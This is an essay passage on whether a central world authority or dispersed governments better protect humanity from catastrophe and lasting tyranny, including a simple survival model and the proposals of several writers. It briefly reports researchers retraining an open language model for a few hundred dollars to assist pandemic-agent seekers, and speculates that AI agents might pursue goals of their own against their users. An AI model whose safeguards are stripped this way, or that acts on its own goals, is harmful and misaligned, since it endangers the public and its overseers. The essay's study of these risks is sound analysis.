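Bostrom argues for a strong centre on the assumption that it could prevent catastrophes. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay replying to him, argues that empowering a global government would probably raise the overall risk to humanity's survival, even if his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. A commenter on the essay pointed out that mass surveillance helps against a man-made pandemic only if the government uses it to stop the pandemic and doesn't do more harm with it afterwards. The commenter thought neither was likely under any familiar form of government, and suggested very good vaccines as an alternative.

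In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Bryan Caplan explains why a repressive government might be especially bad at dealing with coming disasters. People under a totalitarian government hesitate to warn of a disaster because the warning sounds like disloyalty. In June 1941, days before Germany invaded, a source inside the German air force reported that an attack was ready, and Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report. Caplan therefore argues that one of the harms of totalitarianism is that it makes other disasters worse. He adds that such governments can be very effective when they take a problem seriously and can solve it by mobilising resources, as Stalin did when he wanted a nuclear bomb.

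The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 post on Windows on Theory, that trying to achieve perfect safety is "doomed to fail" and would take away people's liberty. He notes that there really were Soviet spies in the United States when Senator McCarthy was hunting them, but Americans still came to think the hunt was not worth the freedom they lost.

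Defenders of world government don't have to promise perfect safety. If it halved a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through a century without one would rise from 37% to 61%. But partial protection achieves nothing in Bostrom's worst case, in which any one of thousands of plotters could kill everyone.

Somin's alternative has the same weakness. He thinks a few large powers could handle most global problems by agreement, and gives the example of greenhouse gases, most of which come from the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China. A small country would do little damage by staying out of a climate agreement, but it could do a great deal of damage by sheltering one dangerous laboratory.

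### Caplan's estimates

Caplan is best known in this debate for fearing that centralised control could succeed. He thinks totalitarian governments fell because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the system could no longer be sustained. Communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. More determined parties could have avoided reform by considering only hard-line candidates for leader in Moscow and by killing Deng Xiaoping in China.

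He worries most about technologies that would solve the problem of succession. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep secret sceptics out of the ruling party, and longer lives would make successions rarer. He thinks better surveillance of the public would matter less. After Stalin, the Soviet government could keep the country afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year, and the people who ended the system were party members.

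The leaders of a world government would have no freer country to envy, and they could let the world stagnate at little risk to themselves. Caplan points out that officials can apply the rule "avoid all change" more reliably than a rule against only changes that threaten the regime. He expects a world government to begin democratically, perhaps through regional unions like the European Union that gradually merge, or through an environmental agency with worldwide powers. Exaggerated fears of catastrophe could persuade people to create such a government, and it might later become totalitarian.

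Caplan then estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Only what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
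| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan offers these personal judgements mainly to give people something definite to argue about, and they don't fit together perfectly. If $q$ is the chance that the number of countries falls to one, his overall estimate has to be at least $0.25q$, so an estimate of 5% means that $q$ is no more than 20%. But elsewhere in the chapter he writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than 50%, his overall estimate should be above 12.5%. He could say that countries might remain independent in name under a world government, but then it is hard to see why the risk should be as low as 0.1% if their number doesn't fall.

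He also didn't want to frighten anyone. In a 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

### Whether a democratic world government would stay democratic

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Now, any powerful country could become totalitarian and try to conquer the rest, perhaps after a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology. Caplan thought this implausible because modern communications would prevent the leading country from keeping a breakthrough to itself for long enough. That reply is weaker if AI can produce several years of progress during a lead of a few months.

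A reader of Caplan's 2005 preview on Econlib argued that a would-be world dictator would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers, because he would have no foreign enemy. The argument is partly convincing. In *1984*, George Orwell imagined three totalitarian states that kept each other stable by fighting a permanent war. But a dictator can also find enemies at home. Stalin's purges mostly targeted Soviet citizens whom he accused of conspiracy.

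If a world democracy had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, as Somin supposes, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 63%. Somin gives the figure as 37%, but that is the chance that it remains a democracy ($0.99^{100}$, or about 37%).

Countries also recover from dictatorship, however. Let $a$ be the yearly chance that a democratic world government becomes a dictatorship, and $b$ the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes democratic again. In the long run, the share of time that people spend under dictatorship is

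$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 1% and $b$ is 2%, this is one third. If the absence of rivals and a loyal automated army cut $b$ to 0.01%, this rises to 99%. How easily a world democracy would fall therefore matters less than whether anything could restore it.

### The estimates from 80,000 Hours

In 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare (2024) tried to estimate the risk, over roughly the next century, of a totalitarian regime that lasts for many millennia or for ever. He gives a 25% chance that technology will make such a regime possible, a 25% chance that somebody will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplied together, these give a risk of about 0.3%.

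Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.5% a century, which is close to Clare's estimate. But Clare knew Caplan's estimate, and small changes to his own assumptions make a large difference. If his three probabilities were 50%, 50% and 20%, the result would be 5% in a single century. *David Althaus's Shortform* gave the estimate in Clare's article as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the article's current figure. Althaus, a researcher, thought it considerably more likely that a totalitarian regime would control a non-trivial part of humanity's future.

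Clare thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future without ruling the world, through one large country that makes its regime permanent and uses its influence abroad. This gives defenders of central authority an argument, because a world with many governments has many chances to produce such a country and may have nobody able to stop it. Clare accepts that the world might need strong international institutions to prevent other catastrophes, and says he doesn't know exactly how to balance the two dangers.

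80,000 Hours gives higher priority to a less specific danger, which Rose Hadshar describes in its *Extreme power concentration* (2025). She imagines a handful of people controlling most of the world's AI labour and making every important decision about the future. Even if they did this without terror and everyone else were rich, she thinks a great deal could be lost, because a small group might impose its present opinions without ever questioning them. She compares this to a world in which the moral blind spots of the Victorians or the Romans had become permanent policy.

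Hadshar also sets out the arguments for centralisation. A single AI developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, wars between great powers would end if one country held all the power, and fewer people would have access to dangerous technology. She replies that these benefits would come once somebody had won. Until then, the prospect of losing everything could make each competitor more reckless.

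### Hanson's competent world government

Robin Hanson used to worry that a world government would rot. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he admits that he missed a more worrying possibility, that it would work very well but have bad aims. He changed his mind because of futarchy, a form of government he invented. He still thinks existing forms of government "don't seem up to the task" of running a whole world, and expects that a world government built on them would not last long.

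Under futarchy, people vote on how to measure success and then bet on which policies would achieve it. If betting prices indicate a better result with a policy than without it, the government adopts the policy. A few cryptocurrency projects have tried something like this, but no national government has. Hanson thinks futarchy could make very large organisations much more competent.

A world futarchy told to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, but its culture could still drift in ways that "shrink us comfortably toward extinction". This could happen without anyone being cruel or even unpopular, so the usual protections against tyrants might never be triggered.

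Hanson's companion post on Overcoming Bias, *Dangers of Competent Governance*, argues that weak government used to protect people by accident. Rulers could not manage most of life, so families, firms and cultures competed, and harmful customs tended to die out with the groups that kept them. Competent governments could suppress this competition, so that societies with good aims would improve faster and those with bad aims would decline faster. Hanson expects the greater variety among societies to help in the long run, after a painful transition. That seems right if there are many societies and the healthy ones can outlast the others, but if a world government failed, there would be no other society to outlast it.

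Hanson also gives the best reply to his own worry. A very competent government could pursue good aims as effectively as bad ones, and he thinks a large futarchy committed to a goal that could be met only if civilisation survived might be what people need to reach the stars. It would be hard, though, to choose a measure that would still be good centuries later, when the government had become extremely skilled at maximising it.

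### Whether one person can hold both objections

Critics seem to contradict themselves when they argue both that a centralised government would be too incompetent to stop a terrorist and that it could crush every rebellion for a thousand years. A government that incompetent should also fail to stop some rebellions, while one able to crush them all could probably do much of what Bostrom hopes for.

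Hanson avoids the contradiction because his two worries are about different governments. One built from present institutions would rot, while one built from better institutions might not. Other critics could hold both objections because they are uncertain whether a world government would be weak or strong, but they would have to give each less weight than if they were certain of it. Suppose a critic puts the chance of a weak government at 60% and a strong one at 40%, and applies Caplan's 25% only to the strong one. The chance of lasting tyranny is then 10%. But a strong government could also prevent catastrophes, so the critic has to count that protection as a benefit in the same 40% of cases.

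A critic could also argue that a government can be good at repression and bad at nearly everything else. Caplan defends this view in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, on Econlib. A reader had asked how an otherwise inefficient government could run an efficient Thought Police, the force that hunts dissidents in *1984*. Caplan agreed that Orwell had made the force implausibly accurate, since real totalitarian governments persecute many of their own loyal followers. But he argued that communist governments gave people good incentives in the fields they prioritised, such as the army, the secret police, border control, sport and space travel, and that their results there were often among the best in the world.

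North Korea in the 1990s shows fairly clearly that rulers can survive an economic collapse. The Soviet Union stopped supplying it with cheap oil, and the state rationing system that fed most townspeople largely broke down. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland (2007) estimated that 600,000 to a million people, or 3 to 5% of the population, died in the resulting famine. Kim Jong Il's government still went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006, and he kept power until he died in 2011.

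Even so, the government could not control everything it wanted to. Hungry people began to trade food in illegal markets, which kept many of them alive. In late 2009, the government tried to weaken the traders by issuing a new currency and limiting how much of the old one people could exchange. Prices soared, and within a few months officials had to let the markets operate again. Foreign countries had also sent millions of tonnes of food, whereas a world government would have no outsiders to help it. But a regime can keep power through a famine without such help, as the party did under Mao while China was exporting grain.

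So the claim passes the test, at least over decades, but it may not support fears of a tyranny lasting a million years. Such a regime would have to survive unexpected dangers, and Caplan thinks totalitarian governments are particularly bad at foreseeing danger. A government good only at repression could fail to protect people and still oppress them for generations. To do so for much longer, it would need some other source of competence, such as AI systems that gave it truthful information.

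### Who reaches the top

The character of a ruler matters more when nobody can overrule him. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the economy was unlikely to have caused these changes of leader. They found that economic growth often changed markedly, for better or worse, after an autocrat died, but they found no clear effect after the death of a democratic leader.

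Caplan argues that the route to power determines what kind of autocrat emerges. Revolutions favour bloodthirsty risk-takers who believe in their cause. Stable regimes attract more cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers within two generations. One of his readers added that a ruthless founder gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so his successor is bound to be milder. Caplan expects hereditary dictatorships to select least for cruelty, because the heir didn't have to win a struggle.

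Khrushchev and Deng fit this account well. The hereditary cases are mixed. The king of Bhutan pushed his reluctant country towards elections and abdicated in 2006, but Kim Jong Un had his uncle executed in 2013. Caplan generalises from a few famous rulers, and anyone could choose examples to support a different rule.

There is better evidence about people who want much lower positions. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked students in Bangalore to roll dice in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students who reported suspiciously high numbers were more likely to want a government job. But in Denmark, which has very little corruption, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that the more honest students preferred public service. An office seems to attract dishonest people when they expect to profit from it, and a world ruler whom nobody could check would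 be able to profit more than any previous officeholder.

Power may also change the people who get it. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had volunteers play a game in which a leader could take extra money at the expense of followers. Leaders with more followers and more options behaved worse. Those who had scored as honest beforehand behaved better at first, but they too got worse as the game went on. The game was short and the sums were small, so the result is weak evidence of what a century of absolute power would do to someone.

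Herd could reply that these leaders still had something to gain by taking from others, whereas his ruler would not. Hadshar agrees that a perfectly secure ruler would have no rational reason to censor or torture anyone, and that somebody might take power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race. She doesn't find this very reassuring, because spite and fanaticism would remain, and because people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits. Barak would rather not depend on anyone's character. He thinks the United States has done well for 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints. A defender of centralised control such as Bostrom could accept such checks if officials could still act in time to stop an attack.

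How a world government began would therefore matter a great deal. If countries built one slowly by treaty, its first leaders would have won elections and negotiations. Someone who took over the world with AI would, if Caplan is right, probably resemble the founder of a revolutionary dictatorship. A ruler who no longer aged, or who left an AI system to carry on his policies, might never be replaced by anyone milder.

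## Which futures are survivable under near and distant limits

Defenders of centralised control fear that without it nobody could prevent a catastrophe, while critics fear that it would create a ruler nobody could remove. A future is survivable only if it avoids extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent misrule. Whether catastrophe or misrule is the greater danger depends partly on how distant the limits on power are. A small model can show how, though all its numbers are invented.

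### A model of a thousand years

Suppose that a dispersed world, with many independent governments, has the same chance $h$ every year of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. A central authority would prevent a share $p$ of this danger, but it has a chance $m$ of turning into permanent misrule. The chance that a future is survivable for $T$ years is then

$$P = (1-m)\,\bigl[1-(1-p)h\bigr]^T.$$

For a dispersed world, $p$ and $m$ are both zero. The table shows the share of futures that survive 1,000 years.

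| Arrangement | Yearly danger 0.1% | Yearly danger 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed world | 37% | 90% |
| Strong centre: prevents 90% of the danger, 20% chance of permanent misrule | 72% | 79% |
| Weak centre: prevents 20% of the danger, misrule cannot last | 45% | 92% |
| Centre that can oppress but not protect: prevents 20%, 20% chance of permanent misrule | 36% | 74% |

With a yearly danger of 0.1%, the strong centre does nearly twice as well as dispersal. It cuts the danger to 0.01% a year, so about 90% of its futures avoid catastrophe, but misrule spoils a fifth of those. If the yearly danger started at only 0.01%, a dispersed world would lose 10% of its futures. The strong centre would save most of that 10%, but it would lose twice as many futures to misrule.

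The centre does better than dispersal if $m$ is below about $1-e^{-phT}$. For a centre that prevents 90% of the danger, this threshold is 59% when the yearly danger is 0.1%, but only 9% when it is 0.01%.

Nobody knows the real values. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year, though his figure includes lasting tyranny. The 20% chance of misrule is close to Caplan's estimate of 25% for a world with only one country.

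Uncertainty about the danger favours the strong centre, because its advantage over dispersal when the danger is high is larger than its disadvantage when the danger is low. If the two levels in the table were equally likely, 76% of futures would survive under the strong centre, compared with 64% under dispersal. But people would also be uncertain which kind of centre they would get. If a centre that can oppress but not protect were just as likely as the strong one, the average for a centre would fall to 65%, barely above dispersal.

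The model keeps the danger constant, but if a yearly danger of 0.1% lasted only a century, 90% of dispersed futures would survive it, and a permanent centre would be a poor choice. The model also leaves out how the centre comes to power. If the struggle to control it had a 10% chance of ending civilisation, the strong centre's 72% would fall to 65%. The model assumes that a dispersed world never suffers permanent misrule, although Clare thinks one large country could make its regime permanent without ruling the others. It also counts misrule as equal to extinction, and all surviving futures as equally good.

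Another omission is the possibility that independent countries reduce the danger themselves. If they cut a yearly danger of 0.1% by about two thirds, they would do as well as the strong centre without trusting anyone with so much power.

### Combinations of near and distant limits

The limits on destruction are near if hardly anyone can acquire much more destructive power than people already have. They are distant if weapons can keep getting more powerful, cheaper and easier to make. The limits on control are near if a central authority would soon be unable to find out what was happening or get its orders carried out, and distant if it could watch and direct almost everyone.

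| | Near limits on control | Distant limits on control |
|---|---|---|
| **Near limits on destruction** | Dispersal or a weak centre, since there is little to prevent and little to fear from a ruler | Dispersal, with strong barriers against anyone trying to take over |
| **Distant limits on destruction** | Defence, agreements and preparation for recovery, since no centre could police the danger | A strong centre, if people can find a way to keep it from becoming permanent misrule |

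For most of history, the limits on both destruction and control were near. Genghis Khan could destroy cities, but he could not have ended humanity or watched everyone he ruled. Nuclear weapons have since pushed back the limits on destruction, and AI may be pushing back the limits on control.

Distant limits on destruction with near limits on control are probably the hardest combination to survive. A central authority would miss some of the people preparing attacks, and nobody else could be sure of stopping them. People would have to make attacks less deadly, or make sure some survivors could rebuild. If limits on control were distant too, people would have a better chance of preventing attacks, but they would have to worry about whoever did the preventing.

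The table treats control as one ability, but a centre that could easily oppress people but struggled to protect them could be worse than no centre, as in the last row of the model.

The limits can also change after people have chosen an arrangement. A strong centre might be the best choice in a dangerous century and then remain in charge after better defences had made it unnecessary. A dispersed world could still centralise later if it survived that long, but a permanent centre would be hard to undo. Several writers have therefore looked for arrangements between one centre and none.

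### Deudney's mutual restraints

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that people need protection from both anarchy, in which nothing restrains states from attacking one another, and hierarchy, in which one authority rules everyone. He supports a world government, but not one that takes the form of a state.

Deudney explained the difficulty in a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*. Nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy, but they also make it harder to do so in the usual way. States used to form when one group conquered the others around it, whereas nuclear powers can destroy each other much more easily than they can conquer each other. The world as a whole also has no outside enemy to unite against. He therefore expects states to accept increasingly binding restraints on one another while they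 reduce their nuclear forces and make them slower to use. For example, a global agency could hold part of the launch codes and release it only under agreed conditions.

The scheme relies on rivals to limit one another and on destructive power remaining with states, so a shared launch code would not stop a small group with an engineered virus.

Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* argues that it would not work for states either. Russia and China would refuse to disarm under a system that the United States dominated, much as Stalin did in 1946. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, for their part, thought even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was not enough. Since nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, Craig thinks any agency able to prevent cheating would need so much power that it would become the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid. He concludes that only a world state with a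 monopoly on nuclear weapons could end the danger, but he accepts that states would not join one that a single country controlled.

This objection is most convincing when applied to the final stage of disarmament. Ten hidden warheads make little difference while the world has about 12,000, but they could make their owner supreme if everyone else had none. Earlier stages don't need such certainty. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch, though they were still rivals and there was no world state. But the United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, so such restraints can also fail. In the model, restraints that halved a yearly danger of 0.1% would raise the share of survivable futures from 37% to 61%, if they lasted.

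Deudney doubts they will come in time. He used to think that the use of a nuclear weapon would shock governments into reform, but now fears it might lead to a longer arms race and more nuclear attacks.

He also thinks his kind of government could fail if people expanded into space on a large scale. A country that controlled the space around Earth could fire down on everyone else and would in practice rule the world. Even peaceful engineering projects in orbit could have great military power. Settlements on other planets would give Earth the outside enemy it now lacks, and its people might unite under a strict central government to defend themselves. Deudney counts settlement as a threat to human survival because he expects it to create new ways of destroying planets, while its supporters hope it would allow humanity to survive the loss of one.

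### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more hope in changing which technologies people develop. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) discusses an essay in which Buterin argues that the natural limits on rulers' power are disappearing. Modern transport weakened the limit of distance in the twentieth century, which helped make the totalitarian empires of the 1940s possible. AI may now remove the limit of attention, since it could watch and manage far more people than officials can. Buterin points out that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees. He fears that a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, could use similar methods to control a country.

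For this reason, he distrusts plans to save the world by giving a few people great power and hoping they use it well. He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people, especially if they work without a large central authority. He calls this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He hopes that easier defence would also make free government easier, and gives the example of Switzerland, which is hard to invade and easy to trade with.

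Defence can work without stopping every attack. If each person with a disease infects three others, measures that prevent just over two thirds of infections will make the outbreak shrink, even if nobody finds the person who started it. But for a disease that spreads as easily as measles, the measures would have to prevent more than 90% of infections, and somebody could try to design a disease that spreads even more easily.

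Nielsen mentions two speculative defences of this kind. Hannu Rajaniemi, who runs the biotechnology company Red Queen Bio, has suggested wearable devices that could detect new germs and adjust the wearer's immune system in time. The other idea is to make ordinary buildings much safer. High-security laboratory space costs within a small multiple of what San Francisco property does, at very roughly $1,000 per square foot for each. Nielsen thinks a society facing frequent biological disasters might be able to afford to protect its buildings.

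Nielsen considers safeguards inside AI models a poor substitute. Researchers led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars they could retrain an open language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen compares making a powerful AI system safe in this way to making a match fire-safe. Societies deal with fire mainly by changing what surrounds the match.

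Buterin's approach works only if defence is cheaper than attack, or at least affordable, and many separate people are willing to pay for it. It would fail against a weapon with no affordable defence. It could also fail because safety benefits people who didn't pay for it, so companies seeking profit supply too little. Buterin agrees that the market won't choose the right technologies by itself, but Nielsen notes that he doesn't specify how to change the market.

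Dispersed groups can also struggle to act against someone doing harm. Buterin advised Gitcoin, a scheme in which Ethereum users help decide which public projects receive money. After some Twitter influencers did very well in one round, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding in the next, and many users hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups are much better at rewarding what they like than at dealing with what they don't. So even a world with excellent defences might need some authority to stop someone preparing to get around them.

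### Nielsen's limits on the watchers

Detecting such a person probably requires surveillance, and surveillance gives power to the people who do it. Nielsen wants systems that would protect everyone involved through their technical design or the laws of nature. If people had to trust the authority running the system, that authority could turn it against them. He says such systems are not possible with current understanding, though he gives two promising examples.

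Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, but customers may want to keep their designs secret, and publishing the list could help an attacker. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it. The computer could flag a match without revealing the list or the rest of the order.

The other example is a "zero-knowledge" inspection of nuclear warheads, which shows that a warhead is genuine without revealing how it works. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one in 2014. An inspector sends neutrons through a warhead and counts how many come out at different points, but the owner has secretly given each detector a starting count. If a genuine warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through at one point and 1,000 at another, the owner starts those detectors at 2,000 and 4,000, so both finish at 5,000.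 If every detector finishes at 5,000, the inspector knows the warhead is genuine but learns nothing about its design. A fake would give a different total on at least one detector. To stop the owner from choosing starting counts that suit a fake, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on which warhead, and includes a warhead already known to be genuine.

Both methods try to keep the limits on oppression near while pushing back the limits on protection. They can guarantee that the watchers learn only the answer to an agreed question, but somebody still has to choose the question. A government that could add sequences to the DNA list might also be able to change what the same software looked for in people's messages. The warhead test does not detect warheads the owner has hidden, and a DNA list can miss a danger that nobody has recognised.

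Surveillance can also make war more likely by exposing weapons that deter an attack. In his 1983 booklet *Whole Earth Security*, Deudney pointed out that nuclear powers depend on submarines that are hard to find. He now sees signs that better computers and cheap underwater drones are making the oceans easier to search. A government that feared losing its submarines might use them early. So even a surveillance system that treated everyone equally and protected their privacy could increase the danger of war if it exposed such weapons.

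### MacAskill's viatopia and the long reflection

William MacAskill would postpone some of the largest decisions. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He doesn't want to aim for a utopia, because most past utopias appalled later generations. But he thinks solving problems one at a time won't be enough when superintelligence arrives, because many huge problems will come at once and people will have to decide which matter most. He would aim for things that are useful whatever people eventually want, such as wealth, knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He would also keep many options open and help better arguments win over time.

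The long reflection, which MacAskill and Toby Ord have both promoted, is one version of viatopia. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early descriptions of it. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. It would then spend perhaps 10,000 years, or even a million, working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other stars. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 would be only 0.001% of that. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and do it. He would rather have them offer arguments and let people judge, at least at first.

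This proposal works only if the limits on protection are very distant. For a 90% chance of surviving a million-year reflection, the yearly risk of catastrophe would have to be below about one in 9.5 million. Somebody might also have to stop every group that wanted to leave for the stars early, which could require the kind of central power whose dangers people were supposed to be reflecting on. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* raises a similar objection, that setting up the reflection would require making some of the decisions it is meant to settle. Reducing risk and keeping options open also conflict throughout, so people may not be able to finish one before starting the other.

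Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, calls the long reflection "spectacularly bad". Goldstein and Salib worry that it would be illiberal in practice. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years, which would change society in ways that nobody had decided on. They therefore suspect that people could reflect on such a change in advance only by blocking it. MacAskill can reply that he imagines the reflection beginning after technology has advanced far beyond today's. But new inventions could still force decisions on people during the reflection, unless someone restricted those inventions.

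The proposal to reflect later also does little about the main danger, which is that something goes wrong before wise and open-minded people have control. MichaelA quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who argues that if such people do control the future, they will already have avoided most of the terrible outcomes.

Viatopia is broader and may not need a single centre, but its definition can favour risky attempts to create a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib cite a more formal version in which a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best possible outcome. They imagine a small group with good morals that seizes power and has a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the best possible outcome. If failure is worth nothing, the group's plan is worth 10% on average, while keeping markets and democracy is certain to achieve 45%. Only the seizure of power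 could produce a formal viatopia, although it is much worse on average. This is a good reason not to pursue the 50% threshold regardless of risk, but it isn't a reason to stop using viatopia as a rough description of what would help.

### Goldstein and Salib's markets and democracy

Goldstein and Salib doubt that the future needs a radically new kind of institution. They think markets, with democratic governments to correct their failures, will remain the best system even if AI transforms the economy and people settle other planets. In one of their illustrations, many planets govern themselves and belong to larger federations, whose common rules weaken as they cover more worlds. They compare people who predict disaster without radical change to Marx, who recognised real pressures in early industrial societies but didn't foresee how democratic governments would respond.

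One of their arguments helps explain why a democracy might pay for protection against catastrophes. Suppose a country has 1,000 people and its leader has $100,000 to spend. He could give the money to his essential supporters, or buy a defence against epidemics that is worth $1,000 to each person. A dictator who needs ten supporters can give them $10,000 each, so they prefer the money. A democratic leader who needs 501 votes can offer those voters only about $200 each, so they prefer the defence. However, most of the people a defence against a global catastrophe would save may live abroad or not yet be born, and they have no vote. Goldstein and Salib suggest that people who live much longer will have selfish reasons to care about the distant future, but this wouldn't make them pay for everyone else's safety.

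Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it corrects mistakes. Voters don't need to know which policy is best if they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. This works for recessions and failed reforms, but not for a mistake that kills the voters. Goldstein and Salib argue that the harmful side effects of economic activity are almost always local, as when bad driving causes a car crash. Even if they are right, a few exceptions would be enough to create the vulnerable world Bostrom describes. Their case is therefore strongest if the limits on destruction are near, or if democracies can agree on defences of the kind Buterin and Nielsen want.

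Goldstein and Salib rely on rivals and voters to prevent permanent misrule by limiting anyone who seeks complete power. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution, but they point out that none has ever existed and that it isn't obvious how one would arise if democracies were the first to build AGI. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all make domination harder. But people have to enforce these rules, and a leader with an army of loyal machines might not need to obey them. Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents may have goals of their own and come into conflict with the leaders who use them. That could weaken a dictator, but it would give his subjects little reason to feel safer.

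Goldstein and Salib have a better answer to the intelligence curse. Oil states can ignore their citizens partly because the state owns the oil, but in a market economy, citizens could own the AI systems, and the government would need to tax those citizens. Even if one company owned all the AI, voters could elect a government that taxed it or broke it up. This answer depends on who owns AI and who commands the police. Goldstein and Salib accept that a democracy in which the government owned one dominant AGI might be very different from one in which many people owned nearly equal systems.

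Goldstein and Salib also admit that democracy could fail if AI systems could vote. If creating an AI voter cost $10, somebody could match the roughly 155 million votes cast in the 2024 American presidential election for less than $1.6 billion. To prevent this, a country could deny votes to AI systems that merely follow their owners' wishes, cap the share of votes that other AI systems cast, or limit how fast they reproduce. Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would have to be in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. A democracy might therefore need to lock in a few rules to keep everything else open to change, and it would have to choose them before it knew much about the new voters.
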